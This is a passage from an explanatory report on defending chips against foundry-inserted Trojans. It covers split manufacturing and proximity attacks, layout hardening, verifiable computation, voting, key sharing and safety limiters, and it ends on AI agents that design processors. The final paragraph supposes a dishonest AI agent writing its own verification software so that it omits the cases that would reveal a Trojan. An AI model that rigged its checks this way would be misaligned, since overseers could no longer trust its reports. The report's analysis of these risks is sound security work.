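New manufacturing methods will probably make inspection harder, but there is very little public evidence from attempts to find Trojans in chips made with them. The best evidence is about cell size, and it covers only the four libraries that Dorschel and colleagues compared. Among those, look-alike cells were most common at 28 nm.

A complete swap of a transistor's p-type and n-type parts might be easier to spot in many recent chips than it was at 180 nm, even though the transistors are smaller. Many recent processes build the p-type parts from a mixture of silicon and germanium, and germanium looks brighter in some electron-microscope images because its atoms are much heavier than silicon's. Easier detection is only an expectation, and it wouldn't extend to a transistor that the foundry had merely weakened.

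In 2025 Intel began producing processors that receive their power through metal on the back of the silicon. The foundry builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds that side to a supporting wafer, grinds away most of the original silicon and adds the power wiring behind the transistors. The transistors then have metal on both sides, which blocks infrared inspection. A laboratory that wants to photograph them from behind has to strip the power wiring first.

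Power wiring on the back of a chip may also interfere with the method that Sugawara and colleagues used to identify dopants. That method relies on electrons flowing in from the silicon underneath, and a chip with this wiring has very little silicon left there. The contrast might be weaker or different, so somebody would have to measure it on a clean chip before using it to look for Trojans.

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and many products now contain several, which raises the chance that at least one carries a Trojan. Nvidia's B300, for example, has two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Each stack has 12 memory dies on top of a base die, so the package contains 106 dies, not counting the parts that connect them. If one in a thousand of the dies used in memory stacks carried a Trojan, and the dies were mixed at random, about 10% of packages would have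 at least one Trojan among the 104 dies in their stacks.

Stacked dies are hard to inspect because a camera can't see through one die's metal to the next, and examining them under a microscope means removing them one by one without damaging the layers of interest. Electrical tests of the upper dies are also vulnerable because their signals usually pass through the bottom die, which could return false results if somebody had tampered with it. The bottom die of a memory stack also handles all the data that enters or leaves, so it would be a useful place for a Trojan.

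The customer can avoid some of these problems by inspecting and testing a random sample of each type of die before assembly. Manufacturers already test dies at this stage, because one bad die can ruin an expensive package. The customer still has to trust the company that assembles the dies, or check its work separately. An X-ray scan of the finished package should reveal an extra die, but probably not a substitute of the same size with slightly different circuits.

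### Which checks catch which changes

The table covers changes made at the foundry, so it omits checks on the design files. "Silicon" means researchers demonstrated the result on manufactured chips, "simulated" means they demonstrated it only in software, and "argued" means the entry is based only on reasoning.

| Change | Tests of outputs | Power and delay measurements | Electron microscope | Monitoring in use |
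|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dopant fixes a signal | Self-test can miss it (simulated); scan test should find it (argued) | Probably miss it (argued) | Can show it (silicon, 180 nm) | Probably misses it (argued) |
| Analog trigger | Ordinary programs miss it (silicon) | Total power misses it (silicon); delay misses it (simulated) | Should show the added cell (argued) | Counter can find it on guarded wires (silicon, 130 nm) |
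| Faster ageing | Miss it when the chip is new (argued); heat test may find it (argued) | May show gradual slowing (argued) | Probably misses it (argued) | Repeated tests may find errors once they start (argued) |
| Smaller timing margin | Miss it if the inputs that cause errors are rare (simulated); a faster clock may expose it (argued) | Delay measurements may find it (argued) | Depends on how the foundry slowed the path (argued) | Comparison with a clean chip finds errors as they occur (argued) |
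| Power leak with added gates | Miss it (argued) | Leak test should find it (argued) | Should show the gates (argued) | Output checks miss it (argued) |
| Power leak without added gates | Miss it (simulated) | Common attacks miss it (simulated); a triggered leak stays hidden at other clock frequencies (silicon) | May show wrong dopants (argued) | Output checks miss it (argued) |

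## Can divided manufacture or a hardened layout prevent tampering?

The checks described so far look for changes the foundry has already made. A customer can also try to prevent the foundry from making a change useful to an attacker, either by withholding part of the design or by leaving no room in the layout for extra gates.

### One chip from two foundries

A foundry makes a chip's transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring above them, numbered M1, M2 and so on from the lowest. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the front end of line (FEOL), which here means the transistors and the lowest wiring. A trusted foundry then adds the upper wiring, called the back end of line (BEOL). It can use older equipment because the upper wires are wider. If a customer had the lock made this way, the untrusted foundry would see all 511 cells, but many wires would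 stop at its last layer, and it wouldn't know which gates they join.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the method to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in about 2006, according to Perez and Pagliarini's *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020). The US government had reason to be interested because it had stopped making chips at its own factory at Fort Meade, and the "trusted foundries" it used instead could not supply everything it needed, as described in Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013).

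In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the Trusted Integrated Chips programme to develop split manufacturing. In the slides from IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011), the outside foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and a secure US facility would use the last one to eight. The programme would start with a 130 nm process and reach 22 nm after five years, according to the call for proposals reprinted by SAM Daily (2011). CIO's *US intelligence group wants to change the way chips are made* reported that the agency's goals included "100% assurance" that designs contained no malicious circuitry.

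Several research groups have made working chips, including an FPGA, by split manufacturing. Perez and Pagliarini report that almost none of the chips in three demonstrations were faulty, and that splitting made them about 5% slower. These results are good evidence that two foundries can build one chip, but they don't show how well the method hides a design.

### What the first foundry can guess

Suppose the split cuts 20 connections, each from one output to one input. The first output could go to any of the 20 inputs, the second to any of the remaining 19, and so on. This gives 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible circuits, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with 500 cut connections, which could be joined in about 10^1134 ways.

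These numbers overstate the protection because the possible circuits are not equally likely. Layout software places connected cells close together because short wires take up less space and reduce signal delay. In one benchmark circuit with about 847,000 gates, half of the connected gates are less than 3 µm apart. If such hints leave an average of 1.4 plausible candidates for each connection, 20 connections leave only about 1.4^20, or 840, possible circuits. For 500 connections, Patnaik and colleagues calculate that about 10^73 would remain. The true circuit is among the remaining ones only if every list of candidates contains the right connection.

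An attacker who wants to insert a Trojan may not need the whole circuit. If only one of the 20 connections matters, even a random guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

Rajendran and colleagues published the first "proximity attack" in 2013. Their software picks an unconnected input and lists the unconnected outputs in other blocks of the circuit. It removes any that would create a loop, since ordinary logic rarely contains loops, and connects the input to the nearest remaining output. It repeats this until everything is connected.

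In 2016 Wang, Chen and colleagues improved on this with a "network-flow" attack, which looks for the best overall set of connections instead of choosing them one at a time. It also rules out connections that would overload a gate or make the chip too slow, and uses the direction each cut wire was heading. Other groups added information about the wiring or trained machine-learning models on completed layouts. The table shows results that Perez and Pagliarini collected.

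| Attack | Gates in circuit | Last layer made by the first foundry | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity, circuit laid out in blocks | 6 | Not stated | 100% |
| Proximity, circuit laid out in blocks | 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Proximity, no blocks | 3,513 | Not stated | 42% |
| Network flow, no blocks | 3,513 | Not stated | 93% |
| Proximity, no blocks | 94,249 | Not stated | Under 1% |
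| Network flow, no blocks | 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
| Best of four proximity methods | 847,000 | M2 | 5.5% |
| Machine learning | 847,000 | M4 | 2.6% |
| Machine learning | 847,000 | M6 | 2.1% |

Split manufacturing alone clearly doesn't protect a circuit of a few thousand gates. The attacks do much worse on large circuits, but that is only partly reassuring. On the largest circuit, one method chose the right connection in fewer than 1% of cases, but its lists of candidates included the right one 82% of the time. An attacker interested in a few particular wires could study those lists by hand. The attacks also date from 2013 to 2018, and newer machine-learning methods might do better. However, the machine-learning attack in the table needed complete layouts to learn from, which the first foundry might not have.

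Another attack, by Chen and colleagues, doesn't use distance. It treats the missing wiring as a set of switches with unknown settings and uses a SAT solver to find settings that give the right behaviour. It recovered circuits equivalent to the originals at 3,513 and 94,249 gates. An attack of this kind needs correct outputs from a working chip to rule out wrong settings. Patnaik and colleagues assume that the attacker has no such chip because the first foundry acts before any chip is finished. This is reasonable for the first batch, but by the time the foundry makes a second, somebody there may have bought a chip from the first.

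Splitting at a lower layer also helps, because it cuts more connections and leaves fewer hints for an attacker. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, ran the network-flow attack on a protected version of a circuit with 3,512 gates. The attack recovered 4% of the connections when the first foundry stopped at M1, 39% at M3 and 71% at M6. But if the first foundry stops at M1, the trusted foundry has to make some of the finest wiring on the chip, which requires the kind of advanced factory the customer was trying to do without.

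### Making the missing wires harder to guess

One defence is to place the cells so that distance reveals less. Sengupta and colleagues measure what it reveals with a quantity called mutual information:

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D).

X indicates whether two cells are connected, D is the distance between them, and H is the attacker's uncertainty. H(X | D) is the uncertainty left once the attacker knows D. If knowing the distance doesn't help predict connections, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Placing all the cells at random reduced the mutual information by about 97%, but increased some requirements, such as power or area, by up to 600%.

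They therefore tried arrangements with less overhead. One colours the gates so that no two connected gates share a colour, then puts each colour in its own region of the chip. A gate's nearest neighbours are then mostly gates it isn't connected to. Another groups gates by type, because gates of the same type are seldom connected. On average, these arrangements reduced the number of correct guesses by a factor of 5.3 for a split at M1, but only 1.7 at M3 and 1.2 at M6. They also used about 50% more power, and two of the three versions needed about 60% more area, increases that few commercial customers would accept.

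Patnaik and colleagues instead give the layout software a wrong circuit. They swap connections in the netlist at random until the circuit gives wrong outputs for practically every input, then have the software lay it out. All the hints in the lower layers therefore point to the wrong circuit. The upper wiring restores the right connections, and they use an equivalence checker to confirm that the finished design matches the original. On small circuits, the network-flow attack recovered 94% of the connections in ordinary layouts and none of the swapped ones. The method also works with splits at higher layers, which are cheaper. Patnaik and colleagues allowed overheads of up to 20% for small circuits and 5% for large ones.

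This is a strong result against known attacks, but it isn't a proof. A foundry that knows about the defence could look for connections that make no sense in a real design. Patnaik and colleagues consider this difficult but leave it as an open problem.

Two other defences come with proofs. One is k-security, which Imeson and colleagues proposed in 2013. The designer moves enough wires into the upper layers that the first foundry can't distinguish any protected gate from at least k − 1 others. With k = 8, an attacker who wants to alter one particular gate has to pick one of eight at random or alter all eight. The proof holds even if the attacker has the complete netlist. However, moving so many wires can make signals take about three times as long, according to Sengupta and colleagues.

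The other defence with a proof makes the circuit depend on a secret key. Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, add gates that work correctly only if each receives the right constant, 0 or 1. The first foundry makes the cells that supply the constants, but the designer places those cells at random in the layout and runs their wires only through the upper layers. With 128 such connections, a guess at the whole key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. In their tests, the network-flow attack got 51 to 54% of the key bits right, hardly better than chance. The chips became about 10% smaller, because the method also removes some of the original logic, but they used 15 to 20% more power and were about 6% slower.

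The 2^128 figure rests on a narrow proof. The theorem covers only an attacker who uses the network-flow strategy, and Sengupta and colleagues only argue informally that other attacks would fail too. They also assume that the attacker has no working chip. Most importantly for Trojans, an attack counts as successful in the proof only if it recovers the entire circuit. The network-flow attack still recovered 15% of the ordinary connections when the layout was split at M4 and 32% at M6. A Trojan that reads an encryption key from a recognisable group of registers might need some of those connections but none of the 128 secret ones.

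The k-security proof therefore covers an attacker who knows the design and wants to find one gate in it, while the secret-key proof covers an attacker who wants to learn the design. Perez and Pagliarini think split manufacturing makes little sense if the attacker already has the netlist, because there is then no design left to steal. That is true of theft, but an attacker who knows the design may still want to insert a Trojan, and many chips contain processors whose RTL is public. Publishing the RTL helps outsiders check a design, as with the Baochip-1x, but it also gives a foundry much of the information that splitting is supposed to hide.

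### Targeted and crude changes

Hiding connections mainly protects against targeted changes. To turn off the privilege check in a processor, for example, an attacker has to find the wire that carries the check's result. If 1,000 wires look equally likely, altering one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the right one, and a wrong guess will probably cause an error that a scan test reveals. Altering all 1,000 would be even easier to detect.

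The first foundry still makes every transistor, so it can carry out crude attacks without knowing what each one does, such as making all of them wear out early or weakening some at random. It can also recognise large structures such as memory blocks from their shape.

The trusted foundry has one opportunity to check the transistors, because the wafers arrive unfinished. In 2014 Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi proposed adding test wiring to a few sacrificial chips to test the first foundry's work thoroughly. This could reveal poor reliability that an ordinary test of a finished chip would miss. Like other sampling methods, it is unlikely to detect a change that affects only a few chips.

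### Compatibility, cost and collusion

The two foundries' layers have to fit together. In modern processes, a foundry makes each wiring layer together with the vias beneath it, so the split has to come just above a metal layer, and the trusted foundry's vias have to land on the first foundry's wires. If the trusted foundry's smallest via is 100 nm wide and needs a margin of 20 nm on each side, those wires must be at least 140 nm wide at that point. A low split also cuts through ready-made parts, which somebody then has to redesign. Perez and Pagliarini note that a standard cell typically uses two metal layers and a memory block four or five.

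A working group of US defence and chip companies judged in NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) that split manufacturing would not be practical in the near future. The group explained that every pairing of two foundries' processes is in effect a new process that somebody has to develop and qualify. The masks have to line up, and the materials have to stick together and survive changes in temperature. Foundries would also have to license some of their most closely guarded information to each other. The group saw more promise in comparing sample chips with their layouts under a microscope and in dividing a design among several chips.

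A secret key might remove the need for a second foundry. Sengupta and colleagues suggest bringing the 128 connections out to the chip's contacts so that a trusted packaging company could set each one to 0 or 1, but they left this for future work.

Perez and Pagliarini wrote in 2020 that split manufacturing was not part of the supply chain, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used it for regular production since. A secret defence programme could be using it, but ordinary customers can't buy it as a service.

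Even if they could, the method would protect them only as long as nobody gives the first foundry the upper layers. Patnaik and colleagues state this assumption, which is awkward because the two foundries have to exchange technical details to make their layers fit but must never exchange the design. One dishonest employee at the trusted foundry or the design company could leak the upper layers by copying a file. Once chips are on sale, the first foundry could learn the upper layers without direct collusion, because a laboratory can strip a finished chip and photograph its upper wiring.

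*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat of a Trojan from such alliances. The rating is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the company that combines the parts of the design all work together. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because a person who knows the circuit can choose a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add gates to a finished layout, where they are easier to find.

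These ratings rank the combinations but don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. Rekhi and colleagues don't discuss split manufacturing, but if their ranking is right, it guards against the manufacturer, the less dangerous party. It wouldn't stop a malicious designer, because the trusted second foundry would complete a Trojan that was already in the layout. In their other example, design theft, the threat grows when a manufacturer works with somebody who has a working chip. That combination would also help an attacker reconstruct the missing wiring of a split chip.

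### Leaving no room for a Trojan

A customer who has to give one foundry the complete layout can try to make that layout hard to alter, which engineers call layout hardening. A Trojan needs space for its gates and wiring, and it must not slow the circuit so much that the chip fails. The designer can therefore pack cells tightly around sensitive registers and use up the nearby wiring space.

The best test of this idea is a contest with layouts for a 7 nm process, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2024). Four competing teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened a set of layouts, while a red team of three experts tried to insert Trojans. Every hardened layout had to meet its speed target and all the manufacturing rules. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

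The organisers banned filler cells and spare gates, which designers often include for late repairs. Defenders had commonly used them to plug gaps, but an attacker can delete them and take the space without affecting the circuit. An attacker with the layout file and commercial design software can also move the customer's own cells to make room, although many earlier studies had assumed that attackers would use only existing gaps. The software's functions for late design changes automate much of this, and researchers had already used them to insert Trojans into chips that were then manufactured.

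The red team found exploitable weaknesses even in highly optimised layouts, although the defenders were skilled, had three times as many hours and could look at the altered layouts that the organisers returned to them. Hardening alone therefore can't be relied on to keep out a capable attacker.

The rules also helped the attackers. The organisers told them which registers held sensitive data and how fast each circuit had to run, whereas a real attacker might have to work out both from the layout. The attackers didn't have to hide their Trojans from later tests, which Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge might expose them. The contest used only design files, so it didn't test whether the Trojans would escape detection under an electron microscope.

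Hardening could still be worthwhile if it makes inspection easier. An attacker who finds a convenient gap only has to add a few gates. Without such a gap, the attacker may have to move dozens of the customer's cells, and each moved cell is another difference between the chip and its layout. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would improve the chances of detection.

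## Can a chip's outputs be checked instead of the chip?

A customer who can't establish what is inside a chip can still use it if something simpler and trusted checks each result. This works best when a result is much easier to check than to produce, as with matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI software. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check. If the chip returns a matrix C, the customer picks a column r of random numbers and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million multiplications.

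For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the chip returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (2, 3), A(Br) is (104, 236) and Cr is (104, 239), so the customer rejects the answer. The check would miss this error only if the second number in r were 0. The customer has to choose r after the chip has answered, because a chip that already had r could return a wrong matrix that passes.

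This check would catch a wrong answer equally well whether the Trojan causing it was in the RTL or added at the foundry. It needs only the mathematical definition of the task, not a golden chip.

### A slow chip that questions a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) extended this approach to other computations built from additions and multiplications. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for a particular task.) Its system, Zebra, uses two chips. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the fast one, called the prover, and an older, trusted foundry makes the slow one, called the verifier. The prover does the task and then responds to random queries from the verifier, which accepts the result only if all the responses are consistent.

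Zebra represents the task as an arithmetic circuit, whose gates add or multiply whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed prime p. The gates form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The verifier starts from the outputs the prover returned and works back, layer by layer, to the inputs, which it already has.

Each layer has a polynomial whose values include the outputs of all its gates. One wrong gate output gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so the verifier can test a whole layer at a single random point. The correct value there is a long sum that depends on the previous layer, and the sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check that sum without adding it up.

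Suppose the sum has four terms, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and p is 101. The formula g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + 4xy produces these terms when x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 20, but a tampered prover returns 21.

The verifier first asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct reply is 5 + 10x, which gives 5 at x = 0 and 15 at x = 1, a total of 20. To match its false total, the prover must send a different formula, such as 6 + 9x. The verifier then picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 7, where the false formula gives 69 and the correct one gives 75. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance that the formulas agree at the random x, which would hide the error, is at most 1 in 101. The verifier does the same for y in the next round. Finally, it compares the result with the value of g at one random point and finds the mismatch.

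In Zebra, that last value depends on the previous layer's polynomial at two points. The prover supplies both values, and the verifier uses one more random question to merge them into a single value, which it tests in the next round of sumcheck. This continues until the verifier reaches the inputs and can calculate the value itself.

Zebra's formulas are quadratic, so a false one can agree with the true one at two points, and each round misses an error with a probability of at most 2/p. A layer of G gates takes 2 log G rounds (with logarithms to base 2), and merging the two values adds at most (log G)/p. For d layers and m outputs, the chance of accepting a false result is less than

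(log m + 5d log G) / p.

Wahby and colleagues' standard example has 20 layers of 2^14 gates, with p = 2^61 − 1. If it has 2^14 outputs, the numerator is 14 + 5 × 20 × 14 = 1,414, so a wrong output has at most about a 1 in 1.6 × 10^15 chance of passing the check. This limit holds no matter how the foundry altered the prover, as long as the prover can't predict the questions.

### When are two chips better than one?

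The customer could instead have the trusted foundry make a chip that does the whole task. Zebra is worthwhile only if the prover and verifier together cost less than that chip.

If half the gates in the standard example are multipliers, doing the task directly takes about 164,000 multiplications. According to the paper's formulas, the verifier does about 100,000, nearly all to process the inputs and outputs, and the prover does about 64 million. The pair can still save energy because each multiplication uses much less energy on the prover. In simulations, one multiplication used 220 nanojoules in a 350 nm process and 0.21 nanojoules in a 45 nm process. The standard example assumes a 7 nm prover.

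Wahby and colleagues found that Zebra outperforms the trusted chip only when the two manufacturing processes are more than a decade apart and the task involves tens of thousands of operations. Under those conditions, Zebra did two to three times better on large number theoretic transforms, which are relatives of the Fourier transform used in signal processing and cryptography. It did about twice as well on several hundred simultaneous calculations with Curve25519, a common encryption curve. Ordinary programs are unsuitable because comparisons and operations on single bits produce very large arithmetic circuits. A customer who trusts a modern processor would probably do better to run the task on it.

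These results come from simulations and cost models, and nobody seems to have manufactured such a pair. Even where Zebra outperforms the trusted chip, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the untrusted chip unchecked.

The comparison also leaves out preparing the verifier's questions, which takes about as much work as the task itself. Zebra assumes that a trusted party prepares them and delivers them on a hard drive. At 10,000 runs per second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption "preposterous" and counts the preparation. Its system, Giraffe, runs many copies of the same computation on different inputs, so that they share the preparation. With about 30 copies or more, it uses less energy than the trusted chip, but it does less well once manufacturing costs are included.

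### How much have proofs improved?

The general-purpose provers available before Zebra did at least 100,000 times as much work as the task itself, and usually more than 10 million times. Provers for circuits with a regular structure already did much less extra work. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) describes one that took less than ten times as long as a program that simply evaluated the circuit. Giraffe's prover also does about ten times the circuit's work when the batch is large.

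Researchers have since produced proofs for large AI models. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking a proof usually takes from milliseconds to seconds, but in one system they measured, it took 14 to 31% as long as producing the proof. Checking would take longer still on an old, slow verifier.

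One company claims to generate 53 tokens (word fragments) per second with proofs, using a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. This would be a large improvement, but the claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

Systems called zkVMs, such as RISC Zero and SP1, can now run ordinary programs and prove that they ran them correctly. Doing this is still far slower than running the programs directly, according to *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025), partly because zkVMs have to emulate floating-point arithmetic with other instructions.

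Custom chips could make proving faster. *zkPHIRE* (2025) presents a programmable accelerator for sumcheck, the protocol Zebra uses. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (2026) compares sumcheck with a rival method that needs more arithmetic but has a reputation for suiting hardware better. However, only three of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed came with machine-learning tests, all on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

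An overhead of 1,000 is far lower than 10 million, although the two figures come from different tasks and machines. It is still too high for routine use, but it may be acceptable for an occasional important result, especially if the customer has no trusted chip that could run the model.

A customer can check a chip's outputs by repeating a random sample of the work on a trusted processor, which takes less computation than repeating all of it. If the customer repeats 1% of the work, a chip that gives 100 wrong answers has a 63% chance of being caught, but one that gives a single wrong answer has only a 1% chance.

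Another approach is to check everything that leaves the computer. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, in which a trusted device, the Sentry, stands between an untrusted computer and its external connections. The Sentry lets through only the results of correctly executed, approved software. The untrusted processor sends it details of each execution, so the Sentry can check the work with much simpler hardware than the processor's.

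### Three chips and a vote

Without using proofs, a customer can give the same task to three chips from different designers and factories and accept any answer that at least two of them give. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) notes that the Boeing 777's main flight computer uses such a vote to survive faults. The customer still has to trust the circuit that counts the votes, but that circuit needs only four simple gates per output bit, or 256 for a 64-bit answer. A foundry could make it with an old process, which produces chips that are easy to inspect.

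If each chip has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is lower still, because the compromised chips also have to give the same wrong answer at the same time. If all three answers differ, there is no majority and the customer can investigate.

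The calculation fails if the three chips share a source of risk, such as a block from the same supplier or an AI model that wrote all three designs. In the table, each chip still has a 5% chance of being compromised, but part of that risk comes from a shared source that would compromise all three.

| Risk from the shared source | Chance that at least two chips are compromised |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
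| 1% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

Three chips are no safer than one if they share all their risk. The same is true if only two of them do, because those two can outvote the third.

Hiring three design companies therefore achieves little if they all rely on the same AI model, which could put the same flaw in every design. Using different models should help, but the NoTB experiment showed that even four of them can agree on a faulty circuit. A customer may not know which models its suppliers use. No public study seems to have measured how often chips from separate companies share a flaw because their designers used the same AI model.

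Suppliers could also collude, which Wahby and colleagues consider a distinct possibility among the few foundries that can make advanced chips. Even untampered chips may give different outputs because they round numbers differently, so the customer has to specify the arithmetic exactly or allow a tolerance, within which a Trojan could alter the answer.

### Dividing a secret among many chips

Voting among three chips makes secrets less safe. If all three hold the same encryption key, any one of them can leak it. If each chip independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

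Mavroudis and colleagues' system, Myst, avoids this by never giving any chip the whole key. Each chip in a group generates its own random share, and the key is the sum of the shares. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 101, three chips might hold 17, 90 and 36, making the key 42. Someone who learned two of the shares would still face 101 equally likely keys.

To decrypt a message, each chip applies its own share of the key to the message. Combining the partial results gives the same answer as applying the whole key, so the chips never add up their shares.

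The chips must also jointly create a matching public key. Each one calculates a public value from its share, and the sum of these values is the public key. If one chip received the others' values first, it could choose its own so that the total matched a private key it already had. Each chip therefore sends the others a hash of its value before any chip reveals its value.

An attacker has to compromise every chip in a group to obtain the key. If each of k chips is compromised independently with probability q, the group is secure with probability 1 − q^k. For three chips at 5% each, the chance of failure is about 1 in 8,000. Combining chips also protects against bad random numbers, since one chip with a good generator makes the combined result unpredictable. In 2013, researchers broke 184 public keys from Taiwanese citizens' smart cards because some of the cards had faulty random number generators.

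Myst also adds far less overhead than a proof system. The prototype has 120 smart-card chips on one board. Decryption took about 119 milliseconds and signing about 517, and adding chips to a group increased these times by less than 1%. Divided into 40 groups of three, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Key generation is slower because each additional chip adds about 90 milliseconds.

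However, Myst performs only a few cryptographic operations whose mathematics allows this division. The chips must also come from independent sources. Mavroudis and colleagues state that if one company designs them all, the system protects only against attacks at the foundries. The chips' software must be free of malicious code too.

Myst can't guarantee both secrecy and availability. If every chip has to take part, a single malicious chip can stop its group. The customer could require only three chips in a group of five, so that two malicious chips couldn't stop it. But three compromised chips would then be enough to obtain the key. Spare groups help with ordinary failures but not with sabotage, since a compromised supplier's chips may be in every group.

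### What a chip can do without giving a wrong answer

A chip that passes every output check can still leak data through its power consumption, radio emissions or the timing of its answers. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and suggest that this may require separate power supplies and shielding. They point out that a prover could also send information by deliberately failing in a pattern, which an operator who expects occasional hardware faults might not notice.

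Even a correct answer can carry hidden data if the task allows more than one correct answer. A chip that can choose among 16 equally good routes for a delivery van can reveal four bits of a secret with each choice. The customer can prevent this by specifying exactly one acceptable answer, though doing so is hard for tasks such as writing text.

Output checks also can't stop a Trojan from causing a shutdown. A verifier can reject a wrong answer, but it is usually too slow to supply the right one in time. Voting among three chips is more robust, because the system can keep running on two working chips if the third fails.

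A check also does not help if it finishes after the machine has acted. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres in a tenth of a second, while proofs for large AI models take minutes. The machine must either wait for the check or have some other protection.

### Limiters for machines

For a chip that controls a machine, a trusted limiter can provide that protection by checking only whether each command is safe. Suppose a crane's trolley is two metres from the end of its track and can slow down by one metre per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/2 metres to stop. If the limiter and brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the trolley travels another 0.1v metres, so the safe speed satisfies

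v²/2 + 0.1v ≤ 2,

which gives a maximum of about 1.9 metres per second. The limiter needs only a position sensor, a speed sensor and a little arithmetic to enforce this, however complicated the crane's main controller is.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, shows why such protection should be independent. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that blocked dangerous settings, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the Therac-20, where the separate hardware had prevented harm.

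A customer has to trust everything the limiter depends on, including its sensors. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings to the monitoring system. A limiter that got its readings through the untrusted controller could receive false readings in the same way, so it needs its own sensors and wiring.

The limiter's output also has to be the only route to the motor. A second cable or a wireless connection from the controller would let commands bypass the limiter. The safest design runs the motor only while the limiter sends a signal and engages the brakes when that signal stops, so a cut wire or a loss of power stops the machine.

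The limiter must be hard to alter. In 2017 attackers installed their own code on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which they could reportedly do because somebody had left a switch in the programming position. A limiter with fixed logic and no network connection would be much harder to attack this way. It can also be simple enough for engineers to prove its rules correct, and it can run slowly enough to be made with an old manufacturing process in which every gate is large enough to inspect.

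Even a perfect limiter enforces only the rules its designers wrote. A controller could ruin a batch of medicine while keeping every temperature within the permitted range, or wear out a machine by starting and stopping it thousands of times. It could also keep issuing forbidden commands until the limiter shut the plant down.

Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop, so the limiter has to hand control to a simple, trusted backup controller while the backup can still recover. Engineers then have to verify the backup as carefully as the limiter and work out how far the main controller can go before recovery becomes impossible.

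## How far can a chip designed by an AI be confirmed today?

By October 2026, AI agents (language models that can operate design software and act on the results) had written complete processors from short descriptions. AI models had also helped engineers design a large commercial chip that now runs. The evidence that these designs are correct varies a lot, and is strongest where the developers could compare a design with something the AI had not written.

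### Processors written by agents

The best-documented case is VerCore, a small processor with the RISC-V instruction set. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their company's agent a 219-word list of requirements, and within 12 hours it produced the RTL, the tests and a layout. The design software calculated that the processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the 1.6 they had asked for. But the layout uses ASAP7, an academic kit based on predictions of a 7 nm process, and no foundry makes chips with it. Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Tom's Hardware covered it in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, and there seems to be no public report that anyone has since.

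The agent checked VerCore against Spike, a RISC-V processor simulator written by other people. It ran the same software on Spike and on a simulation of VerCore, and compared their registers and memory accesses. One comparison exposed a bug. After a jump, VerCore executed an instruction that it had already fetched and should have discarded, which wrote a wrong value to a register. The agent traced the fault and corrected it.

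Spike is a good reference because the agent didn't write it. But the comparison covered only the programs the agent ran, so a Trojan triggered by one particular value would almost certainly have gone undetected. The agent also wrote the comparison software, and a dishonest agent could have left out the cases that would have revealed a Trojan.

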